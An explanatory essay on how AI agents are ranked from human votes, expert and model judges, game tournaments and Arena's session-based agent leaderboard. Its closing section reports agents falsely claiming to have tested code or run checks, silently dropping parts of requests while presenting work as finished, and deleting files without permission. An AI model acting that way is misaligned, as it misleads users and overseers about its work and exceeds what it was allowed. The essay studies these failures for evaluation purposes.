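These agents are old by now, and the leader failed almost half of its tasks. Its 27-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also uncertain, because the rough formula given earlier, 681/√n, gives a margin of error of about 45 points for the difference. Wang and colleagues report a better than 90% chance of detecting a 50-point difference when a pair of agents has more than 200 votes. But 2,201 votes over 66 pairs average only 33 per pair, so most of the precision has to come from indirect comparisons.

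Some agents rank differently in Computer Agent Arena than on static benchmarks, which use fixed tasks and usually score only the final result. UI-TARS-1.5 and OpenAI's Operator both rank above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two web-browsing benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. In the arena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led them by 48 and 76 points respectively, both more than the margin of about 42. CoAct-1 came fifth in the arena, despite a reported record of 60.1% on the benchmark OSWorld-Verified.

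The tasks explain part of the change. Users' instructions averaged about 17 words, were vaguer than those in the benchmarks, and more often had no single right answer. Wang and colleagues sorted 1,000 of the tasks by whether they resembled those in OSWorld, and scored the agents separately on each group. UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on both groups. Each group has fewer votes than the full set, so small changes in order may be due to chance.

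CoAct-1's rank probably also depends partly on what the site showed voters. The agent can write code and call software tools as well as click, and it did well on technical tasks such as debugging, but on everyday tasks it often chose the wrong tool. The screen recording did not show the resulting errors, so voters saw the agent fail for no visible reason. The recording may also have hidden good work, since voters could not give credit for code they did not see running. With 110 votes, CoAct-1's score also has a margin of error of about 65 points.

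### What users reward in an agent

Correctness was the best predictor of votes. Ranking the 12 agents by the share of tasks marked correct, instead of by score, reverses the order of only five of the 66 pairs. This agreement overstates how well votes track success, because the same person cast the vote and marked the task. People's overall impressions can influence what they report about errors, as Hosking and colleagues found with written texts.

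Users also responded to how an agent worked. In 100 cases that Wang and colleagues studied closely, some agents won without finishing the task because they had understood the request, made progress or tried to correct their mistakes. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. The questions may not explain the wins, since Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator were good at asking for missing details and may have won for other reasons.

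When both agents succeeded, neither the number of steps nor the delay between steps consistently affected the vote. People watching recordings may mind a slow agent less than people waiting for it to finish.

To check the labels, three annotators independently judged a sample of 100 runs. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72 for preferences and 0.78 for correctness. Both are higher than most of the agreement levels reported earlier for chat answers, although the different samples and measures make an exact comparison impossible. One likely reason is that people can often see whether an agent uploaded the right file, but have no such evidence about which essay is better.

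### Comparing finished work

Another approach compares only the finished files. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built the tasks in *GDPval* from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compared the models' files with a professional's without knowing who had made which. The researchers concluded in October 2025 that the best models were approaching the experts' quality. Because one competitor is a human professional, the results show how models compare with professionals as well as with each other.

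In one task, an audio technician must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The drummer needs a loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, which each need their own connection box. An untrained voter might choose the more attractive drawing and overlook a missing box that a sound engineer would probably notice.

Experts are slow and expensive, so OpenAI also offers an automatic grader for the 220 tasks it has made public. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the same 220 tasks for an Elo ranking in which language models judge the battles. Every competing model works in the same harness, Stirrup, which provides web browsing and a command line. This keeps differences between harnesses from confusing the comparison, but a model that works better in another harness may rank too low.

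The leading scores in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* are close together.

| Model, at its highest listed setting | Elo rating | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ±27 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1809 | ±24 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are 36 points apart, which is just within the margin of error on their difference, about 37 points if the errors are independent. Any of the first five could therefore be the best. On Arena's coding leaderboard, by contrast, Fable 5.2 comes first by a wide margin, and Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks 24th. The two rankings cover different work and use different methods, so their disagreement does not show which is closer to human preferences.

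Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, has called GDPval-AA "not a good benchmark". According to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Calls Out GDPval-AA Benchmark as Uninformative*, he objected to an earlier version in which a single Gemini model judged all the work. The objection is serious because GDPval's authority comes from its experts, and reusing their tasks doesn't reproduce their judgment. A judging model could still rank the systems much as experts would, but testing this would require experts to judge a sample of the same battles.

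The current version uses a panel of judges. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* page explains how a panel works in AA-Briefcase, the company's benchmark of longer office projects. For each comparison, the benchmark draws one of three judges, which come from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Claude Opus 5, one of the three, would therefore decide about a third of the comparisons involving its own work. Suppose it would win 40% of these comparisons under a neutral judge and 68% when judging itself. If the other two judges were neutral, it would win about 49% overall and still gain about 65 Elo points. A majority vote of all three judges could overrule it, but would take three times as many judgments.

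AA-Briefcase also corrects for judges' random errors, which shrink the gaps between ratings. It uses a method called Crowd-BT, which estimates how often a judge recognises the better work. If judges pick A's work in 62% of comparisons and recognise the better work 80% of the time, A's work is really better in 70%, and the correction raises A's lead from 85 points to 147. Artificial Analysis found that the correction changed the scores but largely preserved the order. Crowd-BT cannot correct a consistent bias, such as a liking for attractive slides, so AA-Briefcase also includes a checklist of facts that the work must get right, and rates analysis and presentation separately.

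### When the rules choose the winner

Game tournaments need no judge, and their results don't record anyone's preferences. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents, which combined nine models with four harnesses. The agents played 480 three-player matches across ten strategy board games, including Carcassonne and Azul. The researchers treated each match as three pairwise results, in which the winner beats the other two players and second place beats third, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to them.

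They also reported the share of opponents that each agent finished ahead of. Three of the models competed in two harnesses.

| Model | Harness | Result in that harness | Result in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Codex | 75.4% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen Code | 70.2% | 58.3% |
| DSV4-Pro | DSH | 60.4% | 54.2% |

The effect of the harness also varied by game. Compared with OpenCode, Qwen Code raised Qwen3.8-Max's result by 33 percentage points in Carcassonne and lowered it by 33 in Ark Nova. Each agent played only 12 matches per game, so a 33-point difference is eight pairwise results out of 24. Some of the largest differences are probably due to luck, but an additive score for the harness would not capture any that are real.

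Skill carried over fairly well from game to game. A ranking from nine games put 83.9% of pairs in the right order for the tenth, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.66. But a model's results could still vary widely between games. GPT-5.6-Terra beat 50% of its opponents overall, but 79% in Brass: Birmingham and 33% in Azul.

Zhang and colleagues also entered ISMCTS, a search algorithm that picks moves by simulating many possible continuations. Although it cannot answer a question or write a letter, it finished ahead of 45% of its opponents, a higher share than five of the 12 language-model agents achieved. The comparison is approximate because ISMCTS played in separate matches.

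Games also allow evaluators to test ways of saving runs. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe how Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, keep a ranking of language models over ten games up to date. A scheduler starts with the same target number of matches for every pair. After each batch, it fits Bradley–Terry scores for that game and calculates its confidence in the order of each pair:

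q = Φ(|d| / s)

Here d is the difference between the two scores, s is its standard error, and Φ uses the normal curve to convert their ratio into a probability. If A leads B by 60 points with a standard error of 50, q is 88% and the scheduler keeps the full target. If the standard error falls to 30, q rises to 98%. The scheduler begins to reduce the target when q exceeds 95%, and can raise it again if q falls. In use, this reduced the number of matches by about 62%.

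These savings can lead to errors if results are not transitive. The scheduler takes q from the fitted scores, which depend on matches against all opponents. Suppose A has a much higher score than B but usually loses to B, as happened between some of the card-playing agents in *ALPHA-KITTEN*. The scheduler could then treat A as clearly better and stop requesting matches between the two, which would show that B usually wins.

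To combine the games, Plomecka and colleagues weight each result by one divided by the number of results in that game, so every game counts equally. Equal weighting is still a choice, and someone who wants an agent for negotiations may care much more about the suite's bargaining game than about checkers.

### Why Arena's agent leaderboard has no battles

In June 2026, Arena launched an agent leaderboard that did not use the pairwise votes the site was known for. Arena wanted a method that could keep up as agents' tasks became more varied and complex, combine several kinds of evidence, and separate the effects of an agent's components.

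Battles are also poorly suited to long sessions. Arena found that after an agent's first reply, users took back control 50% of the time and handed over more control 22% of the time. In one session, a user and an agent worked on an underwater vehicle's autopilot for 162 turns, with 494 tool calls. In a battle, that user would have had to correct two agents as their projects diverged.

Arena instead gives each session one randomly chosen model and measures what happens. The site originally adopted pairwise votes because some raters are stricter than others. Randomisation solves the same problem without direct comparisons, because with enough sessions each model gets a similar mix of strict and generous raters.

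For each signal, Arena estimates how much better a model does than the average of a fixed mix of models. The estimate for model t is

effect of t = Σ(wY for sessions with t) / Σ(w for sessions with t) − Σ(wY for all sessions) / Σ(w for all sessions)

Y is the outcome of a session, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. The weight w is q/p, where p is the probability that the site assigned the session's model and q is that model's share of the fixed mix. q is usually the same for every model.

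Suppose three models have the following results in 1,000 sessions.

| Model | Chance of assignment | Sessions | Success rate | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 500 | 60% | 0.67 | +10 points |
| B | 30% | 300 | 50% | 1.11 | 0 |
| C | 20% | 200 | 40% | 1.67 | −10 points |

The unweighted success rate over all sessions is 53%, because the site showed the best model most often. The weights give each model equal influence, which lowers the average to 50% and puts A's effect at +10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±4 points. If the site had shown C more often instead, the unweighted average would have fallen, but the effects would have stayed the same apart from random variation.

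The estimates change when a model joins, as Bradley–Terry scores with a fixed average do. A fourth model with a success rate of 70% would lower A's effect to +5. GPT 5.5 led the first table in June with 10.7%, and on 13 August Arena (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 12.19%. The difference between these scores doesn't measure how much better the later model was, because each score is relative to the models ranked at the time. Arena also gives more weight to recent sessions.

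The same formula can handle agents with several randomly chosen parts, with the weight becoming the product of one ratio per part. At launch, Arena estimated effects only for the main model, which decides what tools to use. Unlike the additive Bradley–Terry model, this method doesn't assume that a harness helps every model equally. But the average effect it reports can still be misleading. In the example with two models and two harnesses, both models would have about the same average effect, although each works much better in one harness than in the other.

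### Which signals express a preference

The launch version averaged the effects on five signals.

| Signal | A good result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task is approval | User |
| Praise or complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints | User |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | User |
| Bash recovery | After a failed command, the agent soon issues one that works | Computer |
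| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that does not exist | Computer |

Confirmed success is the signal closest to a pairwise vote, although the user judges only one agent. Praise and complaints also express how the user feels, but they may depend on the agent's manner as well as its work. Steerability is a mixed signal, because a user may accept a fix out of satisfaction or fatigue. The other two signals measure technical reliability, and a user may never notice a failed command that the agent quickly fixed.

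Missing reactions can bias these signals even when the site assigns models at random. Suppose two models each fail 40 of 100 tasks. Users of the first model click "disapprove" after every failure, while half the disappointed users of the second leave without clicking. If every satisfied user clicks "approve" and Arena counts only tasks with a click, the first model's measured success rate is 60% and the second's is 75%, even though they performed equally well.

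Arena revised the leaderboard on 18 November 2026. Its coding index now lists task completion, praise or complaint, steerability and the reliability of commands, and gives the results as numbers that look like Elo ratings. Claude Fable 5.2 has a score of 1,487, which is 107 points above Claude Opus 5.5. These scores come from separate sessions rather than head-to-head battles, so the lead does not translate into a 65% win rate, as it would on the Elo scale.

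Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks first on the task completion signal with 1,346, followed by Fable 5.2 with 1,338 and Opus 5.5 with 1,334. Fable 5.2's large overall lead must therefore come mainly from the other signals. Someone who only needs finished tasks could choose Sonnet 5.5, which costs $8.38 per task instead of $33.11.

### Conduct that users may not notice

Users can reward an agent only for what they know about, so a false claim can improve a score based on their reactions. For example, an agent might report that it has tested a program when it has not. A user who believes the report may approve the work and praise its thoroughness, at least until the program fails.

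Arena found signs of this problem when it launched the leaderboard. Agents covered every part of multi-part requests in 58% of cases and left a part incomplete in 34%. In the other 8%, they silently dropped a part and presented the work as finished.

In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which compares how 27 models behaved in 90,000 real sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

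The index can detect failures that the user missed, but it does not measure preference. Someone has to define misconduct and decide how serious each kind is, and users might weigh the failures differently. A user who keeps backups, for example, may forgive a deleted file sooner than a false report. The index is also imprecise for rare failures. With an average of about 3,300 sessions per model, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions would appear about three times. A model with one such failure and a model with five could easily have the same underlying failure rate.
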